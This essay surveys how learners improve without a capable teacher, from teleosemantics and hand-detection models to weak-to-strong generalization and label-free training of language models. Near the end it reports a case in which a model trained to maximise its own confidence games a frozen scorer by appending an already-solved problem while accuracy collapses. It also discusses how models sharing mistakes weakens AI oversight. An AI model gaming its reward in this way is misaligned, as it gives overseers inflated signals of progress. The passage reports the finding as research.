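Random cropping is much closer to a general bias, though people chose it with certain uses in mind. *An Analysis of Self-supervised Pre-training with Dependent Samples* (2026) describes the assumption behind such alterations, which is that whatever they change in a representation is irrelevant to later tasks. Designers usually check this assumption by testing networks on labelled pictures, so some information from the labels gets into the training through the designers' choices.

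A simple selection of this kind can add only a limited amount of information. Locatello and colleagues trained 1,800 networks for each data set, so using labels to choose the best one would supply at most log₂ 1,800, or about 11 bits. That may decide whether the factors come out separately, but it is far too little to specify what a car looks like from every side, and the rest comes from training. The limit doesn't cover the history of the field, in which researchers have compared methods on labelled pictures for decades. Nobody seems to have measured how much that contributes.

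Odaibo's argument needs a different answer. Someone has to provide the word "cat" before a network can report a cat in English, but Le and colleagues' cat unit had formed before anyone labelled it. If evolution counts as supervision, then every animal is a supervised learner, and the term no longer distinguishes learning with a teacher from learning without one. The useful question about any bias, evolved or designed, is how much of the target it already contains.

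### Do different learners find the same groups?

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks with different designs increasingly organise the world in similar ways. They hypothesised that as networks grow larger and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produced their data. If groupings depended mainly on the learner's bias, these networks should organise the world differently. Isola had also worked on the moving-digits experiment, in which the same videos produced very different representations.

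To compare a vision network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. They then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap tended to be greater for language models that were better at predicting text. The best score was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is high or low.

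Later evidence is mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between different models' representations of texts, without any examples of the same text in both. This should be impossible unless the representations have a similar overall arrangement. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling which items were matched. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but networks for pictures and text still agreed on which items were close neighbours.

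*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) warns that the choice of test items can also mislead. Suppose the items are bars at evenly spaced angles. Two networks that treat all angles alike may both represent neighbouring angles as similar simply because the angles form a ring, even if the networks use quite different features.

Doing the same task doesn't guarantee similar representations either. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds features to a network's representation that its output layer ignores. The network's answers don't change, but its representation becomes much more sensitive to changes in colour and cropping. This proves only that such differences are possible. Trained networks might rarely have such features, particularly if training favours simple solutions, which is one reason Huh and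 colleagues give for expecting representations to converge.

Even perfect agreement of this kind would not solve Locatello and colleagues' problem. Turning the axes by 45 degrees doesn't change the distance between any two mushrooms. Each mushroom would therefore have the same neighbours in a network that represents age and wetness separately as in one that mixes them this way, and Huh and colleagues' measure would count the two networks as the same.

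The evidence weakens the suspicion that each network's groupings are an accident of its design. Broad training on similar data seems to lead many networks to represent the same things as similar. But the networks also have similar designs, made by people with similar aims, so the data may not be the only reason their groupings match. A grouping that many networks share also isn't necessarily right for every purpose. Some edible mushrooms look very much like death caps, so networks could all group them together by appearance, and it would be dangerous to use that grouping to decide what to eat.

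### When a cat unit fires at a fox

If the right grouping depends on a purpose, then so does what counts as a mistake. Suppose a unit like Le and colleagues' cat unit also responds strongly to foxes. It might be a cat detector that makes mistakes, or it might correctly detect a wider class of furry faces with pointed ears. This is the same problem as the horse on a dark night, except that there is no labeller to consult.

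Philosophers who defend *teleosemantics* look for the answer in the unit's function. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that can't pump properly is defective, even if it never could. Similarly, a detector whose function is to respond to one thing may respond to other things, and those responses are errors.

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a central role in how internal states come to represent things. An animal may have a state that happens to indicate the presence of food. If learning connects that state to a movement *because* of what it indicates, the state acquires the function of indicating food. It can then be wrong, as when it occurs with no food present. Ruth Millikan puts more weight on whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. The consumer's past successes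 help explain why the mechanism survived, and *Biosemantics* (1989) argues that the state represents the condition those successes required. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines parts of both approaches. For Shea, a system has a task when it reliably produces an outcome and a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised that behaviour. Its internal states represent whatever relations to the world explain how it performs the task.

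Under these accounts, whether the cat unit makes an error by responding to a fox can change over time. During training, the network's task was to reconstruct video frames. If the unit's response to a fox helped to reconstruct the fox, the response was not an error. Now suppose somebody connects the unit to a cat flap, and a learning rule adjusts the connection whenever the flap admits the wrong animal. The connection lasts because the unit usually responds to the owner's cat. If the unit then responds to a fox and the flap opens, the response is an error, although the unit is responding just as it did before.

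The main objection is that functions don't determine exactly what a state represents. Fodor argued this using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The function of the frog's detector could be to indicate flies, food, or small dark moving things. In the frog's natural surroundings these nearly always came together, so natural selection would have favoured the same mechanism under each description. But whether a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake depends on which description is correct.

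Millikan can rule out "small dark moving thing" because frogs survived by eating, but this doesn't obviously decide between "fly" and "food". Dretske discussed a similar difficulty with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In northern waters the magnets point them downwards, away from oxygen that would harm them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby and a bacterium swims up and dies, its magnet has failed to indicate safe water but has correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that learning helps. An animal that can learn to recognise food by sight, smell or sound has no fixed set of cues, and the only thing its cues have in common is that they indicate food. By the same reasoning, a cat flap that could learn to use footsteps and collar bells as well as faces would have a better claim to detect cats. If the owner only ever wanted cats, though, it might still be detecting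 "animals the owner wants inside".

We can at least examine a trained network's history. Researchers often know the training data and the error formula, and they can retrain the network with foxes added or with cats and pointed ears appearing separately. If the cat flap's training had included foxes, and the rule had corrected it for admitting them, "cat or fox" would no longer explain its success. But training always leaves some distinctions untested, and for these the function remains as vague as the frog's. Language models pose another problem, because a model trained only to predict text performs its task correctly when it continues a sentence with a common falsehood. On a function-based account, a false sentence is therefore not automatically an error.

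Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns some of these ideas into tests for parts of a language model. A part represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the part can misrepresent the property. The same tests would apply to a vision network. Le and colleagues showed that their unit carried information about cats. To find out whether the rest of the network used it as a sign of cats, they would have had to turn the unit on while showing the network an image without a cat, and check whether the later layers responded as if a cat were there.

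## Teachers that are simpler than what they teach

A cat flap can learn to keep foxes out only if something registers that the wrong animal has come in. The owner could do that, because she can tell a cat from a fox. A weighing plate behind the flap could do it too if her cat weighs four kilos and most local foxes weigh six, although it would accept any fox cub that weighs four kilos. But a camera that learns from the plate's readings may come to recognise foxes by their faces. It will then reject the cubs as well, as long as cubs are rare and look like their parents.

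In this case the pupil becomes better than its teacher. If that can happen in general, a series of teachers can start with one much cruder than the ability the series ends with. Whether it can happen depends on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes, and on whether animals have anything like the weighing plate.

### How much a pupil can gain from a poor teacher

We can calculate how many examples it takes to make up for a labeller's mistakes. Suppose a labeller is right about each mushroom with probability 0.7, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The learner meets several specimens of one type, with the same gills, ring and smell, and goes with the majority of the labels. After one specimen it is right with probability 0.7. After five, it needs at least three correct labels, and the probability of that is 0.84. After 25, it needs at least 13:

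P(13 or more correct out of 25) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.98

So the learner is right about 98% of the types, although each label was only 70% reliable. A neural network doesn't count votes, but its output approaches the average label, which has much the same effect.

The calculation holds only if the mistakes are independent. Another labeller might always be right about nine of ten equally common types and always wrong about the tenth. Its 90% accuracy is higher than the first labeller's, but the majority label for the tenth type is still wrong after 25,000 specimens, so a learner that follows the labels stays at 90%. Mistakes can also have a common cause unrelated to the type. If the labeller has a cold on 30% of days and gets everything wrong on those days, 25 labels from a single day are no more reliable than one.

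A learner can copy a systematic mistake only if it has access to whatever the mistake depends on. Suppose the labeller mislabels mushrooms picked after dark, and the learner isn't given the time of picking. If people pick all the types at all hours, the mistakes are spread across the types and average out like random ones.

People can also learn from unreliable feedback. Pevtzow and Harnad (1997), in *Warping Similarity Space in Category Learning by Human Subjects*, asked students to sort computer-generated textures by two imaginary artists, Percy and Quincy. In one version the feedback was only 90% reliable, and the students knew that it would sometimes be wrong. Some of them learned the categories anyway, and became better at telling a Percy from a Quincy when they saw the two in succession. But the experiment does not show that people can become more accurate than their feedback, because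 a student needed only about 80% correct answers by the end of training to count as a learner.

### Learning about hands from things that move

Hands are hard to learn about from pictures because they constantly change shape and rarely stand out from the rest of a scene. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a model that learns to find hands in video without labels. Its first teacher is a rule that detects "mover events", in which something moving reaches a stationary thing and makes it move or change.

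The rule divides the picture into small squares and responds to a square when four things happen in order:

1. The square looks the same for at least two seconds.
2. Movement enters it and leaves again within a second.
3. The square settles down for at least two more seconds.
4. It now looks different from how it looked before.

A hand that takes a cup from a table satisfies the rule, because the square that showed the cup now shows bare table. A ball that knocks the cup away could satisfy it too. The rule contains no description of a hand and doesn't separate objects from their background.

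The model cuts out a patch around each event and labels it a hand. About 65% of these patches do show one. Ullman and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 2,500 of the cut-out patches, with 2,500 nearby patches as examples of non-hands. The classifier's most confident detections were right 97% of the time, though they covered only 2% of the hands in the test videos. The noisy-label calculation may explain why these detections were so much more accurate than the training examples. Patches that show hands have a lot in common, and the mistaken ones probably have less.

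Not every crude cue is good enough. Ullman and colleagues compared the 2,500 best patches from several other methods:

| Cue | Patches that showed a hand |
|---|---|
| Regions likely to contain an object | 0.2% |
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Features typical of pictures with people in them | 1.8% |
| Any strong movement | 16.8% |
| Mover events | 64.7% |

A detector trained on patches with any strong movement was right in only 27% of its most confident detections, compared with 91% for one trained on mover events from the same videos. Because babies spend a lot of time looking at their own hands, another detector was trained on videos that adults had recorded of theirs. It reached about 15% on freely moving hands and less than 5% on hands handling objects.

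The first detector misses most hands because it has learned mainly about hands that are grasping something. To extend it, the model follows each detected hand for up to two seconds, which adds pictures of the same hand in other shapes. The model also trains a second detector that finds hands from the surrounding body, by following a chain of features from the face to the hand. When the first detector recognises a hand at the end of an arm in an unfamiliar position, the second learns that position, and when the second finds a hand from a familiar arm position, the first learns what that hand looks like. After three rounds, the combined detector performed nearly as well as one that Ullman and colleagues had trained on hand-labelled examples from the same videos.

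Mover events also teach the model to judge where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they pick it up, so at each event the model records the face and the direction from the face to the event. Given a new face, it finds the ten most similar faces in its records and averages their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers.

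The designers built in the mover rule, the tracking, a method for learning chains of body parts, and a ready-made face detector. The mover rule falls far short of the ability it teaches. It can't find a resting or waving hand, and it found no events in a video of people walking about. The face detector, by contrast, can already do everything the model needs it to do. Ullman and colleagues justify including it by citing evidence that babies can detect faces before they learn to follow a gaze.

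Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, tested the idea on children who had been nearly blind from cataracts since infancy and had surgery at an average age of about eleven. A face on a screen turned its head, or moved only its eyes, to one side. A balloon then appeared on that side or the other, and the child had to touch it. Children who follow a gaze automatically are faster when the balloon appears where the face is looking. With head turns, this advantage was 60 milliseconds for the late-treated children and 42 for children with normal sight. With eye movements alone, it was 52 milliseconds for the children with normal sight, even though they saw blurred pictures, but only 1.5 for the late-treated children.

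When Zohary and colleagues blurred the model's videos to about the level of the children's sight before surgery, or worse, more than 60% of the mover events it detected were still real contacts between a hand and an object. The model could still learn from these events to judge gaze from the head. So the children could have learned to follow heads before surgery, when they couldn't see eyes well enough to learn from them. After surgery they could see eyes well enough, but they looked at people's eyes less than other children did. Zohary and colleagues conclude that the internal teaching was no longer available. The results fit this account, but they don't show that the children learned from mover events. Any theory in which children learn about gaze early, from whatever they can see at the time, would predict something similar.

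### Does the brain start with a face detector?

If babies had a complete face detector at birth, part of the hand model's teaching would rest on an unexplained ability. Newborns do turn their eyes and heads further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. In *Biology and Cognitive Development* (1991), Mark Johnson and John Morton suggested that this comes from a crude innate mechanism that responds to blobs arranged roughly like two eyes and a mouth. In their account, this mechanism keeps real faces in the baby's view, and a separate one learns from them what faces look like. The first mechanism would be a teacher much like the mover rule, since three dark blobs on a board can set it off.

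Experiments on monkeys have produced conflicting evidence about whether even this much is innate. Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred faces to other objects and could tell individual faces apart.

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes a later experiment with a different result. Carers wore masks for a year while raising newborn macaques, and room dividers kept the monkeys from seeing one another. Brain scans then showed none of the regions that respond mainly to faces in normally raised monkeys. Regions for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in the usual places, so the deprivation hadn't simply damaged their vision. Even after the monkeys began to see faces, their face regions never became as strong as normal ones. The original report, by Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone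 and colleagues (2017), adds that these monkeys did not look preferentially at faces, whereas normally raised monkeys did so before their face regions had formed.

The brain scans are good evidence that monkeys need to see faces to develop normal face regions, though they can't rule out that such regions start to form and then disappear without use. The two studies contradict each other more directly on whether the animals look at faces, and nobody seems to have settled why. There may be an innate cue of the kind Johnson and Morton proposed if Sugita is right, but if Arcaro and colleagues are right, macaques at least have to rely on more general biases.

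Artificial networks suggest that it might. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise objects after removing every picture with a face from its training images. The network still formed units that responded mainly to faces, though they were less specific than usual, and it showed no significant deficit in recognising or distinguishing faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units even in networks with random weights. This is not very surprising, because with enough random units some will respond slightly more to faces than to other things, as one did in Le and colleagues' untrained network. Still, such a weak preference could be enough to start with. The labeller in the calculation was only 20 points better than chance, and one much closer to chance would also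 work, given more examples.

### Two senses that correct each other

A learner with two sources of information about the same thing can use each to teach the other. Suppose one module judges mushrooms by sight and is right with probability p, and another judges them by smell and is right with probability q. Their mistakes are independent, and neither module makes more mistakes on one kind than on the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

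P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

If smell is right 70% of the time (q = 0.7), the modules agree with probability 0.3 + 0.4p. They agree on 54% of mushrooms at p = 0.6 and on 66% at p = 0.9. Any change that makes sight agree more often with smell therefore makes sight more accurate. The system doesn't need any information about which answers are right. The method fails only if smell is no better than guessing, because then 2q − 1 is zero and agreement doesn't depend on p.

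There is a cheap way to cheat. If both modules call every mushroom edible, they always agree. Becker and Hinton avoided this in their network for seeing depth by using a score that rewards agreement only when the outputs vary. For two outputs a and b, it is

½ log₂ (variance of a + b / variance of a − b)

If the two modules' outputs each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the variances of their sum and difference are 3 and 1, and the score is 0.79 bits. At a correlation of 0.9, the variances are 3.8 and 0.2, and the score rises to 2.12 bits. Two modules with constant outputs gain nothing, since neither the sum nor the difference varies.

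Virginia de Sa applied the idea to categories in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* (1994). She pointed out that the sight of a cow tends to come with a moo, even though it has no "homuncular" label. A network for sight can use the category that a network for hearing assigns to the moo as its label, and vice versa. She showed that reducing the disagreement between the two networks is a reasonable substitute for reducing their errors, and that it works particularly well when the senses confuse different categories, which is the independence condition again.

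In her first tests, both networks received measurements of spoken vowels, which she had paired by vowel, so the pairing relied on someone who could already recognise vowels. De Sa and Dana Ballard removed this help in *Category Learning Through Multimodality Sensing* (1998) by pairing a speaker's lip movements with the sound of their speech. The speaker's mouth produced both, so nobody had to match them. The networks learned to classify the syllables about as well as supervised ones.

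Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell proved a related result in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). Suppose two views of each example are independent once we know its category, and each view would be enough to learn the category from randomly mislabelled examples. Then an initial detector only slightly better than chance can be improved to any desired accuracy with unlabelled examples. In their experiment, one view was the text of a university web page and the other was the text of links pointing to it. They started with labels for 3 pages about courses and 9 other pages. Training on those labels alone gave an error rate of 11%. Having a classifier for each view label more pages for the other to train on reduced it to 5%.

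These systems have built into them two channels, the assumption that what the channels share is worth learning, and usually the number of categories. Neither channel needs to detect the target well at the start. But the channels may share something other than the intended target. If a kitchen is noisy whenever the light is on, the outputs of the visual and auditory channels can match perfectly by tracking only the light. Similarly, Tian and colleagues' network ignored a moving digit when both of its views contained the same background.

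### Letting the consequences decide

Harnad argues that a learner needs correction but not a teacher. If primroses were edible and all other flowers toxic, he says, the consequences of eating them "would be supervision enough". He notes elsewhere that the world determines the consequences of how the learner sorts things. Pérez-Gay, Thériault and colleagues define supervised learning in the same broad way in *How and why does category learning cause categorical perception?*, so that it includes learning from rewards.

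His other example, sorting newborn chicks by sex, is a skill that can be learned without a master. Anyone can keep a chick for a few months and see whether it lays eggs, so the learner can check a difficult judgement about a chick with an easy one about the grown bird. Experts say that the skill takes years of practice under a master, which seems to imply a regress of teachers, but the first master didn't need a teacher.

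Harnad thinks that unsupervised learning can't replace this kind of correction because, he says, it only follows and sharpens the "natural landscape" of similarities in its input. It would easily separate boomerangs from pictures of Jerry Fodor, but it couldn't determine whether to sort chicks by sex or by species, because both are correct. He seems right about the chicks, but he probably underestimated how much unsupervised learning can find in its input. Networks trained on unlabelled video have learned to separate objects from their surroundings, which takes far more than exaggerating similarities between pixels.

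Even with perfect feedback, it can be hard to find the features that matter. Pérez-Gay and colleagues asked 42 people to sort textures into two invented kinds, "Kalamites" and "Lakamites". The kinds differed in three to six small patterns, depending on the difficulty of the task. After each answer, a computer told people only whether it was right, so they had to find the relevant patterns themselves. After 400 attempts, 28 had learned the difference, 10 had not, and 4 were borderline.

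Rats seem to have a built-in tendency to connect illness with tastes. In a 1966 experiment, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water and set off a light and a click whenever the rats drank. Rats that later became ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while rats that got electric shocks did the reverse. This tendency greatly narrows the search for what caused an illness, but it doesn't specify which foods are poisonous.

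*The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, by Cangelosi and Harnad, describes a simulation in which consequences appear to teach a learner from scratch. Small neural networks forage among 40 mushrooms on a grid. They should eat mushrooms with black spots and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom has both, they should also return to the place later. Three other features are irrelevant. The 20 most successful of every 100 foragers reproduce, with random changes to their starting weights.

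Cangelosi and Harnad call learning from the mushrooms' features "toil" and learning from other foragers' calls "theft". All the foragers first learned to eat and mark by toil. Some then learned to return by toil and others by theft. The best thieves correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best toilers. When the two groups competed, thieves made up the whole population in fewer than ten generations. But Cangelosi and Harnad stress that not everyone can learn by theft. The calls mean something to a forager only because it has learned some categories directly.

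This supports the idea that a chain of teachers has to end in some other kind of learning. It doesn't show that learning from consequences is enough, although Cangelosi and Harnad describe toil that way. After each action, the simulation program compared the network's outputs with the correct action and call, and adjusted the weights by back-propagation. The program therefore already had the correct answer for each mushroom. When a forager failed to mark a mushroom it should have marked, the program supplied that answer, whereas a real animal would only have felt pain.

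Game-playing programs are better evidence. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights. It was given the rules and a method for searching ahead, but no human games. Its teaching signal was the result of each game, and a short program can recognise checkmate. That program can't distinguish a strong midgame position from a weak one, but AlphaZero learned to do so well enough to beat the strongest chess programs of the time. However, it needed millions of games, and an animal learning about poison wouldn't survive millions of mistakes.

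### What counts as an outcome

An animal can also learn from the difference between what it expected and what happened. *When, Exactly, is there an Outcome that should Drive Learning*, from the textbook by Randall O'Reilly, Yuko Munakata and colleagues on LibreTexts, distinguishes four versions of this. A child may name an object and have a parent correct her. She may silently expect her parent to say one word and then hear another. She may push food off her high chair and compare what she sees with what she expected to see. Or her brain may try to reconstruct what she has just seen and compare the result with the original.

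Only the first case needs a teacher who intends to correct her. The second still depends on someone who knows the word. In the third, the answer comes from gravity, and in the fourth it is the input itself, as with an autoencoder.

But the network also has to compare its expectation with the outcome at the right moment. Activity in a brain changes constantly, and most of it isn't the outcome of anything. If the comparison happens too early, the child's brain will treat part of her expectation as the result. LibreTexts calls this timing problem "the biggest remaining question for error-driven learning". A solution could hide a homunculus, because a part that picked out the moments worth learning from would seem to need to understand what was going on.

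The textbook suggests two possible signals. The first is a fixed rhythm with a cycle of about a tenth of a second. During each cycle, deep layers of the cortex predict the activity that the senses will produce in the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. The real activity arrives in the last quarter of the cycle, and the network learns from the difference. This signal is very simple, since a clock doesn't have to recognise anything. The second is a burst of dopamine, which follows an unexpected reward or punishment and could make the network learn more strongly at that moment. This needs more machinery, because something has to detect rewards and predict them. The textbook suggests that the brain probably uses several such signals, but leaves the question open.

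A clock and a comparison are far simpler than any concept the child learns, and they don't help her choose between concepts.

### Weak models that train strong ones

Researchers have also used artificial networks to measure how far a pupil can overtake its teacher. Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did the best-known experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure was the proportion of the gap that the student recovered:

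(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of about 56.6%. The student was a larger network that had already learned from images without labels. It reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. With AlexNet's labels, the student therefore beat its teacher by 7.6 percentage points, which is 42% of the 18.3-point lead it had with correct labels.

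The effects were similar when a model about as good as GPT-2 taught GPT-4 to do language tasks. Also encouraging GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when the teacher disagreed typically brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. Ordinary training on the teacher's labels did much worse at teaching a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, recovering only about a tenth of the gap.

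Burns and colleagues caution that GPT-4 had already read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak labels may have indicated which of its abilities to use rather than given it a new one. The experimenter in Fodor's flurg example did much the same for his subject. The image experiment is less open to this objection, because the student had learned its features without labels.

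Later work has mostly tried to explain when the effect occurs. Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur (2024) gave a geometrical answer in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Suppose the student can only learn functions from a certain set, which includes the right one, and that any average of two functions in the set also belongs to it. Training picks the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels. If we measure errors as average squared differences, then

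student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. The student improves because it cannot imitate some of the teacher's mistakes. If it can imitate all of them, the disagreement is zero and the formula does not guarantee any improvement, as with the labeller that always got the tenth type wrong.

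*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) examines teachers who can label only easy examples. Language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This is encouraging for a teacher that can tell which examples it can label correctly, though these models had also been pretrained on a wide range of text.

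Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gained more from weak teachers when the two knew different things, and that more capable models increasingly make the same mistakes. This is a reason for caution, because a teacher and student that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. The evidence so far supports only the claim that a student can outperform its teacher, often by a lot, if it brings suitable features of its own and doesn't make the same mistakes as the teacher.

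### Where the line of teachers ends

A mover rule only compares patches of light, so it passes Dennett's test as easily as the gut's reaction to toxins does.

A critic could object that the concept of a hand might be spread across the parts of the hand model, so that by choosing the mover rule, the tracking and the chain of body parts, the designer had in effect described a hand. We can test this by keeping the same parts and changing the world the system learns from. Ullman and colleagues predict that if young monkeys kept seeing an artificial device move objects, the parts of their brains that respond to hands might come to respond to the device as well. The monkeys would then have used the mover rule to learn about a machine their ancestors had never seen, so the rule could not have contained the concept of that machine. Similarly, if cows barked, de Sa's networks would learn to connect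 cows with barking.

The ready-made face detector doesn't pass this check. In a world without faces, it would detect nothing or mistake other patterns for faces. As long as the hand model relies on this detector, it explains how a learner uses faces and movement to learn to recognize hands, but not how it learns to recognize faces. Three innate blobs or a network's general features might explain that, but the monkey experiments don't yet show which.

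So the line of teachers can end in mechanisms too simple to be homunculi, and in the better-understood cases it does. This answers the objection as it applies to teachers, but it means that more depends on the learner. A clock, a stomach ache or a 70% labeller supplies very little of what the learner ends up with. The rest has to come from the structure of the data and the learner's own biases, which is why the same mover events would teach nothing to a learner that couldn't see what one hand has in common with another.

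## Training a model on its own judgements

In some recent experiments, a language model answers questions and a program calculates a reward from the answers alone, with nothing to indicate which are right. Even a stomach ache gives a learner more outside information, because it depends on what the learner ate. If the model improves anyway, either it has acquired a new target without a detector, or it already contained the detector. The second explanation is more plausible at the outset, because these models have already learned to predict huge amounts of text by people who could do the tasks.

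### Rewarding the most popular answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used agreement among a model's own answers as the reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
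3. Solutions that end in this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training, with a separate training run for each test. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

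| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, the first model did nearly as well as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the correct answers to the same questions.

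Voting works here for the same reason that combining many unreliable labels can produce a reliable one. Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The majority answer from 25 attempts is then right about 85% of the time, so a model that learned to always give that answer would improve from 60% to about 85% on such questions. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right only about 15% of the time, and the same training makes the model worse.

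A real test mixes both kinds of question. With 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second, the expected score rises from 54 to about 64. With 30 of the first kind and 70 of the second, it falls from 46 to about 36. The votes look the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which kind of test the model is taking.

A wrong majority answer produces fewer wrong rewards when a question has many possible answers. On AIME, the most common answer was initially right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a reward is correct even though the majority answer is wrong. If the correct answer is 7 and eight attempts give 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, the two attempts that answer 2 get a reward they don't deserve, but the other six rightly get nothing, so 75% of the rewards are correct.

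This explains less than it seems to, because a high percentage of correct rewards doesn't mean that training favours correct answers. The only solutions that gain from training on this question are the two wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, every reward is wrong if the majority answer is wrong. GPQA's small number of options may partly explain why its scores changed so little, though nobody seems to have tested this.

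Zuo and colleagues also trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the method fails when the model knows too little to begin with. On the easiest problems, the average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer within the length limit rather than learning mathematics.

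### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which needs no vote. Its reward is the model's confidence while it writes. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. If there are V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the confidence at that step is

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V × pⱼ)

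and the reward is the average over all the steps. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The score is the same whichever of the two tokens is the right one.

For each of 7,500 mathematics problems, the model wrote seven solutions, and training made the ones with above-average confidence more likely. The table compares this confidence reward with two others, using the same model (Qwen2.5-3B) and problems.

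| Test (% correct) | Before training | Correct answers as reward | Voting | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what a program outputs) | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 41.6 |

Rewarding a model's confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers for mathematics, and better for programming, which wasn't in the training problems. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, this model had mostly produced repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format, so it probably already had much of the ability and learned to use it in that format, rather than learning arithmetic from nothing.

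Confidence is also easy to inflate. In one test, Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence in the answers. After about 100 training steps, the model in training was ending its answers with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. This raised the score, but accuracy collapsed. They didn't see this behaviour when they updated the scorer along with the model.

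Rewarding a model for confidence can teach it to be correct only to the extent that its confident answers are correct, and models often repeat popular misconceptions with great confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could identify incorrect answers. Probes trained on correctness labels succeeded, but probes trained to predict the model's uncertainty failed.

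### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They call the method Internal Coherence Maximization, and it gives each possible set of labels a score:

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

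To calculate mutual predictability, the model estimates the probability of each label from all the other labelled examples, and a program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The number α sets how much mutual predictability counts towards the score. The second term penalises simple contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without this term, a model could score well by giving every example the same label.

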